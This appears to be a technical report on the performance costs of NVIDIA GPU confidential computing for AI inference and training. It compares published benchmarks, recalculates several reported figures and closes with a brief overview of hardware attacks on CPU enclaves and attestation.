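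Google already rents rack-scale A4X Max machines, based on NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72. NVIDIA says OpenAI uses them for some of its inference, but this does not mean that those jobs run in confidential mode. Jiemian News reports that Google is extending confidential computing to these machines. It also lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as supporting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but does not say which GPUs each company offers or how many a tenant can group.

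Apple is one of the largest customers for the technology. NVIDIA says its GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud. This service handles AI requests that Apple devices cannot handle themselves. The expansion shows that a company with strict privacy requirements is willing to use confidential GPUs in another company's data centre, though Apple can negotiate terms and inspections that an ordinary tenant cannot.

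## What protection costs in inference

Confidential mode cuts a GPU server's token output by 1% to 40% in most published tests, even though the GPU calculates at almost full speed. Most of the loss arises in the serving software, which accepts requests and runs the model. This software is designed to copy data in the background while doing other work, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copies. With modified software, the loss on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs is often below 10%.

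### Putting the figures on one scale

Throughput loss is the fall in tokens per second as a share of the unprotected speed. Some papers use other measures, which make the same result look larger. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, speed fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. They call this a 50% penalty because each step took 50% longer, but the throughput loss was 33.5%. If each token takes a fraction *x* longer, throughput falls by *x*/(1 + *x*).

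Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, divide the difference between the unprotected and protected speeds by the protected speed, so they report a 15.0% loss as a 17.7% "gap". All the throughput losses below are percentages of the unprotected speed.

Latency, the time a user waits, needs to be measured separately from throughput because a busy server can lose little throughput and still make users wait much longer for an answer to begin. Engineers usually measure the time to the first token and the average time between later tokens.

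### How serving software hides copies

A server normally works on many answers at once, producing one token for each per step. The CPU chooses the requests for each step and sends the GPU small tables of positions and settings. The GPU runs the model, picks the next token for each request and sends the tokens back. The CPU then adds them to the answers, checks whether any are complete and prepares the next step.

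The GPU would be idle for part of every step if it had to wait for all this. Serving programs such as SGLang and vLLM therefore prepare the next step while the GPU is working on the current one. The new tokens stay on the GPU for the next step, and the CPU requests a copy to collect later. Normally the CPU can continue as soon as it has made the request.

In confidential mode, the CPU thread that requests a transfer has to wait for it to finish. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that this matters a lot even for a copy of only a few bytes, because the copy cannot finish until the GPU has produced the tokens. The thread therefore cannot start preparing the next step until the current one ends.

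Suppose the GPU needs 6 milliseconds for a step and the CPU needs 3 to prepare the next. Doing this work in sequence instead of overlapping it lengthens each step from 6 milliseconds to 9 and reduces throughput by a third. For a larger model that needs 30 milliseconds per step, the same delay would reduce throughput by only 9%.

The usual fix is to run the copy from a separate CPU thread, called a worker. The copy still blocks the worker, but the main thread can prepare the next step in the meantime.

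### One B200, before and after the fix

Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on one B200 GPU with unmodified SGLang. Protection reduced throughput by 34.4% with 16 requests in progress, 34.6% with 32 and 38.9% with 64. At 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, compared with 74% without protection.

The idle time also lowered the GPU's power draw from 687 to 543 watts, but the server produced far fewer tokens. Dividing power by throughput gives about 29% more energy per token, although Asad and Grunseid conclude that protection does not increase energy use.

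Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-weight model whose design forces SGLang to turn overlap off, lost only 1.7 to 2.8% in confidential mode. The loss was small because the unprotected server also ran without overlap.

Finally, they added a worker thread and other fixes to SGLang and ran Qwen2.5-72B. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256, the loss was at most 0.6%. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Their headline figure of "under 1%" therefore fits the first combination but is slightly too low overall.

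The 72-billion-weight model would probably have lost less than the 8-billion one even without the fixes, because its steps take longer. Verma and Drean found this pattern on an H200, where an 8-billion-weight Llama model lost 8% and a 70-billion one lost 1%. A better like-for-like comparison is the time per token on one GPU, which Asad and Grunseid's worker thread cut from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

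### Counting kernel submissions

Slow kernel submissions can also reduce throughput. Asad and Grunseid checked their estimate of 12 extra microseconds per submission by serving eight requests at once with Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM.

vLLM uses CUDA graphs to group submissions, but it splits the graph at every attention layer. That leaves about 185 submissions per step:

185 × 12 µs = 2,220 µs, or about 2.2 ms

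At the measured throughputs, a step that produces eight tokens takes 4.51 milliseconds at 1,772 tokens per second and 6.79 milliseconds at 1,179 tokens per second. The actual delay is therefore 2.28 milliseconds, within 3% of the prediction.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Asad and Grunseid also calculate the number of submissions from the delay and do not show a separate count. The same formula predicted less than 60% of the delay in their artificial test without graphs. The formula is still a useful guide to what affects the loss, since turning graphs off in vLLM raised it from 33.5% to 48%.

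Command submissions should matter less when each step is long, because the CPU can send commands well before the GPU needs them. Asad and Grunseid expect the added time per step to fall towards 15% at the batch sizes used in real services. A 15% increase in step time would reduce throughput by 13%.

### One setting on a B300

Yin and Wang tested several models on one B300 with vLLM's normal settings. The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models.

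| Model | Protection off, tokens/s | Protection on, tokens/s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, limited to 1.19 requests/s | 1,193 | 1,180 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 | 2,873 | 13.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2,357 | 2,022 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,282 | 3,981 | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 5,583 | 4,040 | 27.6% |

The 1.1% result is a poor measure of the server's capacity, because requests arrived too slowly to keep it fully busy. Yin and Wang summarise the other results as a loss of 13 to 27%. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of one or two percentage points are not meaningful.

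They then turned off vLLM's overlap, which it calls asynchronous scheduling, and ran Qwen3.6-27B with 128 requests in progress.

| vLLM setting | Protection off, tokens/s | Protection on, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (normal) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| Overlap off | 4,153 | 4,104 |

Overlap sped up the unprotected server but slowed the protected one, because vLLM still did the extra work of managing copies that could no longer overlap. Turning overlap off raised protected throughput by 554 tokens per second, recovering 57% of the 972 lost to protection. Protected throughput was then 9.2% below the fastest unprotected setting, and about 1% below an unprotected server that also had overlap off.

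Qwen3.6-35B-A3B benefited less. Its protected throughput rose from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, still 18.7% below the normal unprotected speed. Yin and Wang say the setting recovered about 80% of the loss, but they appear to measure this against the slower unprotected server, with overlap off. For tenants with a mixture-of-experts model, this setting alone is unlikely to eliminate the loss.

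A worker thread worked better than turning overlap off. With 512 requests in progress, it reduced the throughput loss from 16.5% to 8.3%, closing about half of the gap. Yin and Wang say it closed up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the share of unprotected throughput that the server reached. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test, though the same change raised protected throughput by 6 to 7% on an H200.

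### How far software explains the disagreement

In papers published a month apart, Asad and Grunseid emphasise losses of 1 to 3% on Blackwell, while Yin and Wang emphasise losses of 13 to 27%. Much of the difference comes from software, since the low figures are for patched programs and the high ones are for vLLM as most people would install it. With unmodified software, Asad and Grunseid measured even higher losses than Yin and Wang, probably because they used smaller models with shorter steps.

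Software does not explain all of the loss. Yin and Wang's worker thread left a loss of 8 to 15%, while Asad and Grunseid's patched server usually lost about 1%. Besides adding a worker thread, Asad and Grunseid's patches also corrected the tool that chooses the fastest version of each kernel, because the tool had been relying on timers that give false readings in confidential mode. The two teams also used different models, numbers of requests and serving programs, and neither tested the other's configuration.

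Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, come closer to a direct comparison. They ran Gemma 4 31B on the same type of GPU with three serving programs. NVIDIA had adapted two of these, SGLang and its own TensorRT-LLM, for confidential mode. In their tests, confidential mode increased the time between tokens by as little as 1% with adapted software. With unmodified vLLM, the time rose by about 30% on busy servers and more than doubled on lightly loaded ones.

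NVIDIA's own results, in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), also come from patched software. They show performance losses of 1.0 to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs. The page advertises "98%" of normal performance, but the average across its fourteen tests is about 96%. NVIDIA also left an optional setting for faster communication between GPUs turned off in the unprotected server, so the loss might be larger compared with a fully tuned server.

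| Software | GPU and model | Loss | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, unmodified | B200, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| vLLM, unmodified | B200, Qwen3.5-9B | 33.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| vLLM, unmodified | B300, Gemma 4 31B | 11–22% | Verma and Drean |
| vLLM, overlap off | B300, Qwen3.6-27B | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| vLLM, worker thread | B300, Qwen3.6-27B | 8–15% | Yin and Wang |
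| SGLang, patched | B200, Qwen2.5-72B | About 1%, at most 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| SGLang, patched | B300s, Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |

Some optimisations increase the loss. In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together with the main model, which requires extra exchanges between the CPU and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding roughly tripled the overhead on one Blackwell GPU, to about 70%. In Yin and Wang's worst result, which also involved this technique, a server handling one request at a time ran 2.42 times slower with protection on, a loss of 59%.

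### Models that need several GPUs

GPUs that run a model together have to exchange intermediate results, and Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Asad and Grunseid tested patched SGLang on eight B200s with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. They sent 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt, and varied the length of the answers.

| Tokens per answer | Protection off, tokens/s | Protection on, tokens/s | Loss |
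|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the trend to prefill, when the GPUs must combine large amounts of data before they can continue. The GPUs combine much less data in each decoding step, so a longer answer spreads the overhead of prefill over more tokens.

The trend is convincing, but 1.1% is probably too low for the longest answers, and the best estimate is about 3%. Another single run with the same settings showed a loss of 4.8%. When Asad and Grunseid ran the test five times with protection on and five times with it off, the loss was 3.6%, and a second session gave 2.8%.

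On four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%. The better reason to use four GPUs instead of eight is that they delivered 94% of the throughput with half the hardware.

Protection can reduce performance more on long prompts if the answers are short. With 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs lost 9.0% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 14.5% with prompts of about 32,000. This setup split each attention layer across the GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism, and its loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew. Asad and Grunseid recommend avoiding tensor parallelism for long prompts, though the two setups also differed in model and number of GPUs. With 2,048-token answers, even the eight-GPU MiniMax server, which used tensor parallelism, showed no measurable loss on the longest prompts.

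Verma and Drean found much larger losses with unmodified vLLM and Kimi K2.6. With one request at a time, the server lost 54% on eight B300s and 41% on four. With 128 requests, it lost 32% on eight and 27% on four. They suggest running two four-GPU copies of a model instead of one eight-GPU copy when response time matters.

They attribute part of this loss to a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on each exchange between GPUs, which they think would be hard to remove with software. Asad and Grunseid's results give some reason to doubt that. With a single request, their eight-GPU server produced a token about every 5.8 milliseconds and was no slower with protection on. A hundred such delays per token would have added at least a millisecond. SGLang may have avoided or hidden most of them, but confirming this would require testing both programs on the same model.

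### How long users wait

The effect on waiting time also depends on the software. For Qwen3-8B on unmodified SGLang with 64 requests in progress, protection raised the time to the first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds and the time between tokens from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. A reader would hardly notice the slower tokens, but a program that must wait for each answer before requesting the next would take noticeably longer.

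CUDA graphs can affect the time to the first token more than protection does. In the Nemotron test with 16 requests, protection raised this time from 1,058 to 1,114 milliseconds. Using graphs for prefill as well as decoding cut the protected time to 380 milliseconds. NVIDIA's article lists the time to the first token among its measurements but gives no figures for it.

### Results on Hopper GPUs

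In an earlier benchmark on Hopper, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) identified transfers between the CPU and the GPU as the main source of delay. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), also on Hopper, found that protection slowed servers' switching between models and reduced throughput.

PipeLLM, also from 2024, tries to hide the time the CPU spends on encryption by predicting which data the server will send next and encrypting it while the GPU is busy. It also has to predict the order of the transfers, because the encryption counter advances with each one. If the GPU's secure copy channels are the bigger obstacle, as Yin and Wang think, encrypting early would help less with the small copies that delay each decoding step.

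Academic results on Hopper vary almost as much as the companies' results on Blackwell. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, measured a loss of 4.4 to 7.5% for Llama2 7B on an H100 with an early 2025 version of vLLM. Schambach and colleagues, from TU Dresden and two companies, tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an H200 with an early version of TensorRT-LLM and reported a throughput overhead of 35.0 to 62.8%, which they describe as the difference from the unprotected server. A 62.8% fall in throughput would make each token take about 2.7 times as long, but the time between tokens rose by at most 73.9%. The overhead would be consistent with the latency figures if it were the difference divided by the protected speed, which would make the loss about 26 to 39%. Verma and Drean's much better result with TensorRT-LLM came from a later version with NVIDIA's fixes, so the low losses do not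 apply to every version of a program.

Faster GPUs tend to lose a larger share of their throughput to protection, because they shorten the computation but not the delays that protection adds. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

### An H100 under heavy load

Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested a rented H100 in Google's cloud. In one test, protection reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B, which received ten requests per second, and by 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which received five.

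The paper also reports that the average time to the first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%, but these figures mostly measure time spent waiting in a queue. In a second test, the unprotected server could complete only about 1.5 Mistral requests or one Qwen request per second. Requests in the first test arrived several times faster than that, so the average wait for a first token was between about 280 and 504 seconds, which few users would tolerate with or without protection.

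The second test kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever another finished. Each result is an average of three trials. Losses ranged from 10 to 17%, and the Qwen server reached its limit at 32 requests with protection and about 40 without it. At 32 requests, protection lowered throughput by only 13%, but the median time to the first token rose from 2.9 to 20.8 seconds.

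Wang, Waqas and Smith recommend reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for protected servers. That fits their results, since offsetting a 17% loss takes about 20% more GPUs. They do not name the serving software, so it is unclear how much of the extra hardware a patch could save.

### Inference in CPU enclaves

A CPU enclave avoids encrypted copies to a GPU, so its performance losses have different causes. Chrapek and colleagues found that part of the 5 to 11% loss for Llama2 7B under Intel TDX came from using a virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, the loss was 3 to 7%. This figure is fairer to compare with the GPU results, most of which also compare two virtual machines.

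Five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights had overheads of 3 to 13%. Larger batches reduced the overhead, to about 2% in the best case, because the processor did more calculation for each piece of encrypted memory it read.

Badly chosen settings could increase the overhead much more. Running the model across two processors raised TDX's overhead to between 12% and 24%. A server setting that divides each processor's memory into smaller regions, meant to speed up machine learning, raised the overhead from about 5% to 42% because Intel's enclave software did not account for the divisions and placed data far from the cores that used it. Chrapek and colleagues therefore turned the setting off.

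Searches took 6 to 7% longer when a complete document-search system, including its database and the models that rank the results, ran in a TDX enclave. A tenant may not need a GPU for small jobs like these.

### Loading a model and restoring a cache

Protection can also delay a service before it produces any tokens. Yin and Wang measured how long it took to load GPT-OSS-120B's 59 gibibytes of weights onto a protected B300.

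| Loading method | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's normal loader | 287.1 s |
| Same loader with eight threads | 56.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36.3 s |
| Loader with eight reusable GPU contexts | 20.0 s |
| Same, with contexts opened in advance and closed in the background | 8.4 s |

Every test had protection on, so what Yin and Wang call a 34-fold slowdown is a difference between loaders and does not show how much protection slows loading. The normal loader moved about 0.22 gigabytes per second, roughly 2% of what the encrypted link can carry in a single context. Most of the improvement came from general-purpose loading methods, which should also help an unprotected server. The part designed for confidential mode cut the time from 36.3 to 8.4 seconds, and the best result came from a warm run.

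An RTX PRO 6000 took about 18% longer than the B300 with the eight-thread loader, but was within about 5% of it with the other four methods. This suggests that the GPU was not the main limit. Fast loading matters most to a tenant who starts extra servers when demand rises, since a five-minute delay could outlast the busy period.

Some services move the KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, to CPU memory and bring it back when a user returns. In a test that restored about 1.1 gibibytes per request, protection raised the time to the first token on a B300 from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off vLLM's overlap brought that time down to 413 milliseconds.

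Moving less data also helps. vLLM normally sent the CPU large amounts of cache that no later request used. Yin and Wang changed it to save only blocks that had appeared at least twice, which cut the transfer from 2.3 gibibytes to 2.3 megabytes. On a protected RTX PRO 6000, the time to the first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

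## What protection costs in training

In published tests on real hardware, confidential mode made ordinary training on an eight-GPU server take 11 to 27% longer. LoRA, which trains only small additions to a model, took 42 to 48% longer. One study found a slowdown of 41.6 times, but its researchers emulated the encryption between GPUs with their own software because NVIDIA had not released the drivers they needed. Nobody appears to have published measurements of confidential training across several servers.

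### Why training is more exposed than inference

Copies of a model served on separate GPUs can run without communicating, but copies being trained together must all apply the same updates. With data parallelism, the GPUs combine the gradients for all the weights after each batch. With tensor parallelism, they exchange activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, during the forward and backward passes. The GPUs cannot finish a step until these exchanges are complete, so a delay on one link can hold up all of them.

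Training avoids some of the overhead that protection adds to inference. The CPU does not have to collect a new token from the GPU at every step, and text takes up little space. A batch of a million tokens at 8 bytes each is 8 megabytes, which the encrypted link from the CPU can carry in about a millisecond. Images are larger, and when Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on two GPUs with 1,024 images per batch, encryption on the CPU took up 8.6% of the running time with protection enabled.

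The GPU also calculates at nearly full speed unless a kernel uses unified virtual memory, a feature that moves data between CPU and GPU memory when the kernel accesses it. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, found that such kernels slowed down drastically on an H100 because they had to wait while data crossed the encrypted link. A tenant who uses this feature to train a model too large for the GPU's memory should expect a much greater slowdown than those reported below.

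Placing training batches in pinned memory, a common way to speed up data loading, can slow it down in confidential mode. Pinned memory is normally faster to copy from than ordinary memory, but on a B300, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode cut its copy speed from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s. Copies from ordinary memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s.

### An encrypted ring all-reduce

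In a ring all-reduce, the GPUs pass pieces of their gradients around a circle, first adding them up and then sharing the totals. Encryption adds work each time a piece moves. GPU 0 encrypts a piece, computes an authentication tag and sends both to GPU 1. GPU 1 decrypts the piece, checks the tag and adds its own values. The sum is new data, so GPU 1 must encrypt it and compute another tag before sending it to GPU 2.

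In the second half of the operation, the GPUs only pass along finished totals. They still have to decrypt and re-encrypt each one, because every pair of neighbours shares a different key.

With *n* GPUs, an all-reduce takes *n* − 1 adding steps and *n* − 1 sharing steps. In each step, each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. Lee and colleagues count encrypting and computing the tag as one operation, and decrypting and checking the tag as another, so each GPU performs 4(*n* − 1) operations per all-reduce.

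One training iteration usually involves many all-reduces. PyTorch collects gradients in groups called buckets as the backward pass produces them, and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. The GPUs can then exchange one bucket while they compute the next. If an iteration has *k* all-reduces, the count for each GPU is

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

ResNet-50 needs five all-reduces per iteration, which makes 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, needs 142:

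4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704

This number grows quickly as GPUs are added, but the amount of data grows much more slowly, because a larger ring divides the gradients into smaller pieces. The table is based on an assumed 6 gigabytes of gradients for GPT-2 XL.

| GPUs | Operations per all-reduce | Operations per iteration | Data each GPU encrypts per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 568 | 6 GB |
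| 4 | 12 | 1,704 | 9 GB |
| 8 | 28 | 3,976 | 10.5 GB |

Going from two to eight GPUs increases the number of operations sevenfold but the amount of data by only 75%. The overhead of adding GPUs therefore depends on whether the time each operation takes is mostly fixed or mostly proportional to its data.

### The 41.6-fold slowdown

Lee and colleagues wrote CUDA kernels that performed AES-GCM on the GPU and added them to ordinary training jobs. They did not measure NVIDIA's own encryption between GPUs.

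They checked this emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode, but only with one GPU. The emulated training time was within 1.3% of the real one on average for the language models, and within 13 to 16% for two ResNets. A single GPU has no gradients to exchange, so the check covered only traffic between the CPU and the GPU, not the encryption between GPUs that caused nearly all of the slowdown in the later tests.

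On two GPUs, protected training iterations took from 1.97 times as long as unprotected ones for ResNet-50 to 16.78 times as long for GPT-2 Large. On four GPUs, they took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times as long, and the figure for GPT-2 XL rose to 81.8 times.

The average slowdown of 8.68 times is probably a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. Every model on four GPUs slowed down by at least 3.29 times, and GPT-2 XL slowed down by 41.6 times, so the arithmetic mean would be at least 9.7. The paper describes 41.6 as the maximum but also reports 42.36 for GPT-2 Large.

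GPT-2 XL training slowed down so much partly because each GPU had enough memory for only one training example at a time. Gradients are the same size however many examples a batch contains, so the GPUs exchanged as much data as they would have with larger batches but did less computing between exchanges. Engineers often accumulate gradients over several small batches before combining them across GPUs, which would have reduced the slowdown.

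Lee and colleagues instead tried larger buckets, which require fewer all-reduces. The table shows their results for GPT-2 XL on two GPUs. The last column multiplies the number of all-reduces by the overhead of each.

| Bucket setting | Data per all-reduce | All-reduces | Encryption cost of each | Total encryption cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 36% |
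| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 22% |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 10% |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 15% |

Encrypting almost ten times as much data in one all-reduce added only 1.6 times as much overhead, so the emulated encryption's overhead had a large fixed component. But grouping gradients into large buckets makes the GPUs wait longer before starting an exchange, and less of the exchange overlaps with the backward pass.

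With the 400-megabyte setting, training GPT-2 XL with protection took 1.62 times as long as without it on two GPUs and about 3 times as long on four. The four-GPU figure is uncertain because the paper also reports that the setting made protected training on four GPUs 7.31 times faster, which would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown only to about 5.7-fold.

The slowdown was very different when the exchange was organised in other ways. Arranging the GPUs in a tree instead of a ring, which NVIDIA's communication library also allows, made iterations 1.81 times as long, because GPUs in the middle of the tree had more to encrypt and decrypt. Fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed, slowed GPT-2 XL by only 21% on two GPUs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to each exchange involving only part of the model, but the smaller number of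 exchanges, five per iteration instead of 142, probably matters more.

### Would real hardware be this slow?

A rough calculation suggests that the emulation was far slower than NVIDIA's hardware. In the two-GPU tests, unprotected iterations took at least 0.2 seconds. If GPT-2 XL took 0.2 seconds per iteration on four GPUs, a 41.6-fold slowdown would add about 8 seconds to each iteration. Each GPU sends 852 pieces per iteration, so the delay would be more than 9 milliseconds per piece.

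This is several hundred times the delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange that Verma and Drean measured on Blackwell. Large transfers on Blackwell kept about 89% of their normal speed. At 15 microseconds each, 852 exchanges would add about 13 milliseconds to an iteration, or 6% if the iteration normally takes 0.2 seconds.

The 41.6-fold figure is therefore a poor basis for planning training on Blackwell. It does not describe groups of Hopper GPUs either, since their NVLink traffic is unencrypted. The operation count is more useful because it shows why a few large exchanges should take less time than many small ones on any hardware with a fixed delay per operation.

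### Measurements on eight-GPU servers

Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight B200 GPUs with NVIDIA's hardware encryption on NVLink, using Megatron-core and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries for training large models. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, had 41 billion weights and took 15.8 seconds per step with protection on and 13.95 seconds with it off. A mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights took 2.40 seconds per step with protection on and 2.16 seconds with it off.

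Verma and Drean tested two other models on eight B300s and eight H200s, running each setting once. They report the loss of throughput, so the increases in time below are calculated from their figures. For Asad and Grunseid, the throughput losses are calculated from the step times.

| Training job | GPUs | Increase in time | Loss of throughput | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 13% | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
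| 41B dense, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 43B mixture of experts | 8 B200s | 11% | 10% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300s | 27% | 21.0% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 42% | 29.7% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200s | 22% | 18.0% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 48% | 32.3% | Verma and Drean |

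These costs add up over a long job. At 13%, a training run that would normally take 30 days takes almost 34.

Asad and Grunseid report that protection slows training by 10 to 13%, but this range leaves out their result for FP8, an 8-bit number format. Protection added 3.5 seconds to the 14.5-second FP8 step, or about 24%, compared with 1.85 seconds for the 16-bit step. They say that FP8 makes the calculations faster, so communication takes up a larger share of a shorter step. However, their FP8 step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one even without protection.

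If the GPUs exchanged the same amount of data in both cases, encrypting that data cannot explain the difference. One possible cause is that FP8 training has to track the largest values in each tensor to choose scaling factors. This adds small kernels and often small exchanges between GPUs, which confidential mode slows more than large ones. Until someone finds the cause, the advice to use 16-bit numbers for confidential training is sensible.

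### Encryption is only part of the cost

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, but their measurements leave some room for doubt. In their test on four B200s, each all-reduce took about 19% longer with protection on. For this alone to lengthen the 41-billion-weight model's step by 13%, the GPUs would have to spend about 70% of an unprotected step waiting for all-reduces. That is possible, but very high for a well-tuned job.

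The H200 results are stronger evidence of causes other than NVLink encryption. NVLink is unencrypted on these GPUs, yet throughput still fell by 18% when training all of Gemma's weights. Verma and Drean also measured a delay of 9 to 13 microseconds per small exchange on Hopper, almost as long as on Blackwell. They think the GPU's firmware does extra work to set up each exchange in confidential mode, but they could not confirm this because the firmware is closed.

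The LoRA results also suggest that encrypting gradients was not the main cause of the slowdown. LoRA computes gradients only for the small matrices it adds to the model, so the GPUs have far fewer gradients to exchange. If encrypting gradients were the main cause, LoRA should have lost less throughput than full training, but it lost more. The GPUs may still have exchanged other data, such as parts of the original model.

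Verma and Drean explain that LoRA reduces the GPU's calculations but not the number of commands the CPU sends. On a B300, launching a kernel took 26 microseconds with protection on and 7.4 with it off, so a step with 5,000 launches would need about 93 milliseconds more CPU time. A step in which the GPU calculates for several seconds can hide this delay, but when the kernels are short, the GPU has to wait for the next launch.

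In confidential mode, Blackwell also loses a shortcut for all-reduce. The switches between GPUs can normally add up the gradients, so each GPU sends its values once and receives the total. The switches cannot read encrypted values, so the GPUs have to do the adding instead. In a ring of eight, each GPU sends 1.75 times as much data as it would with the shortcut. Handling the extra traffic also takes up some of the cores that would otherwise be training the model.

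### Why the studies cannot be compared directly

The gap between a 41.6-fold slowdown and a 13% one has several explanations. Lee and colleagues encrypted data with software on the GPU's cores, whereas the B200 has encryption hardware in its NVLink connections. Their largest model was also less than a twentieth the size of the dense model that Asad and Grunseid trained, and it processed one example at a time.

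The GPUs also exchanged different data. In most of the emulated tests, they combined gradients for the whole model. Asad and Grunseid instead split their dense model across all eight GPUs with tensor parallelism. In that setup, each GPU updates its own part of the weights, and most of the traffic is activations and their gradients. In their mixture-of-experts test, the GPUs mainly sent tokens to one another's experts. Neither of their tests shows how Blackwell would perform with eight full copies of a model.

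The smaller gap between the two Blackwell studies is also hard to explain. Both used version 595.71.05 of NVIDIA's driver, so the driver is an unlikely cause, but they used different GPUs, models and training software. Verma and Drean used NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel, which may send more commands per step than Megatron-core, but nobody has run the same model with both.

The reported training overheads for ITX, HETEE and TensorTEE are about 2 to 10%, but none of those tests involved several accelerators exchanging encrypted gradients for a large language model, so they are no better guide to the overhead in that case.

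### Training across several servers

The largest models train on thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the biggest job in the industry's MLPerf Training 6.0 benchmarks used 8,192 Blackwell GPUs. No public measurement of confidential training has used more than eight GPUs.

In such clusters, network cards normally read GPU memory directly and send the data over InfiniBand or a version of Ethernet called RoCE, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes. Confidential mode blocks this route. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPUs to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but they did not test this. NVIDIA's published Blackwell benchmarks cover only inference.

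Two published claims about scaling do not show that this problem is solved. Superuser, an online magazine about open-source cloud software, describes Blackwell's confidential mode as scaling out to jobs on several servers, but that description concerns what the hardware can support, not how fast it runs. Dhar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their design's overhead did not depend on the number of nodes in the data centre, but none of their tests had several accelerators training one model.

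The existing figures give a rough estimate of the slowdown. If two servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, each GPU holds an eighth of the model and exchanges about 10 GB of gradients with its counterpart in the other server. This would take 0.2 seconds over a direct connection at 50 GB/s and about a second over the encrypted path through the CPUs at 10 GB/s.

The extra 0.8 seconds would add about 5% to the dense model's 15.8-second step. It would add about 33% to the step of the mixture-of-experts model, which has a similar number of weights but takes only 2.4 seconds per step. With many servers in a ring, each GPU would send up to twice as much data, which would roughly double both percentages.

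The real cost could be higher than the estimate, which assumes that all eight GPUs can use their encrypted paths at full speed at the same time. Nobody has shown that they can. The cost could also be lower, because the estimate assumes that none of the exchange overlaps with computation, and training software usually overlaps some of it. A tenant planning a large run could learn more from a short trial on two servers than from any published figure.

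Jobs that fit inside one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks would avoid the network, but NVIDIA has not published training results for its Rubin GPUs in confidential mode.

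## Published attacks and how they bear on the threat model

Researchers have stolen attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. They used a stolen key to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running unprotected software. Others have broken AMD's CPU enclaves with software alone, which a dishonest provider could do remotely. Published attacks on GPUs in confidential mode have exposed much less, mainly the size and timing of transfers.

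### Tapping the CPU's memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The attacker must be able to open the server. The latest attack, TEE.fail, also requires control of the server's operating system, which a provider normally has.

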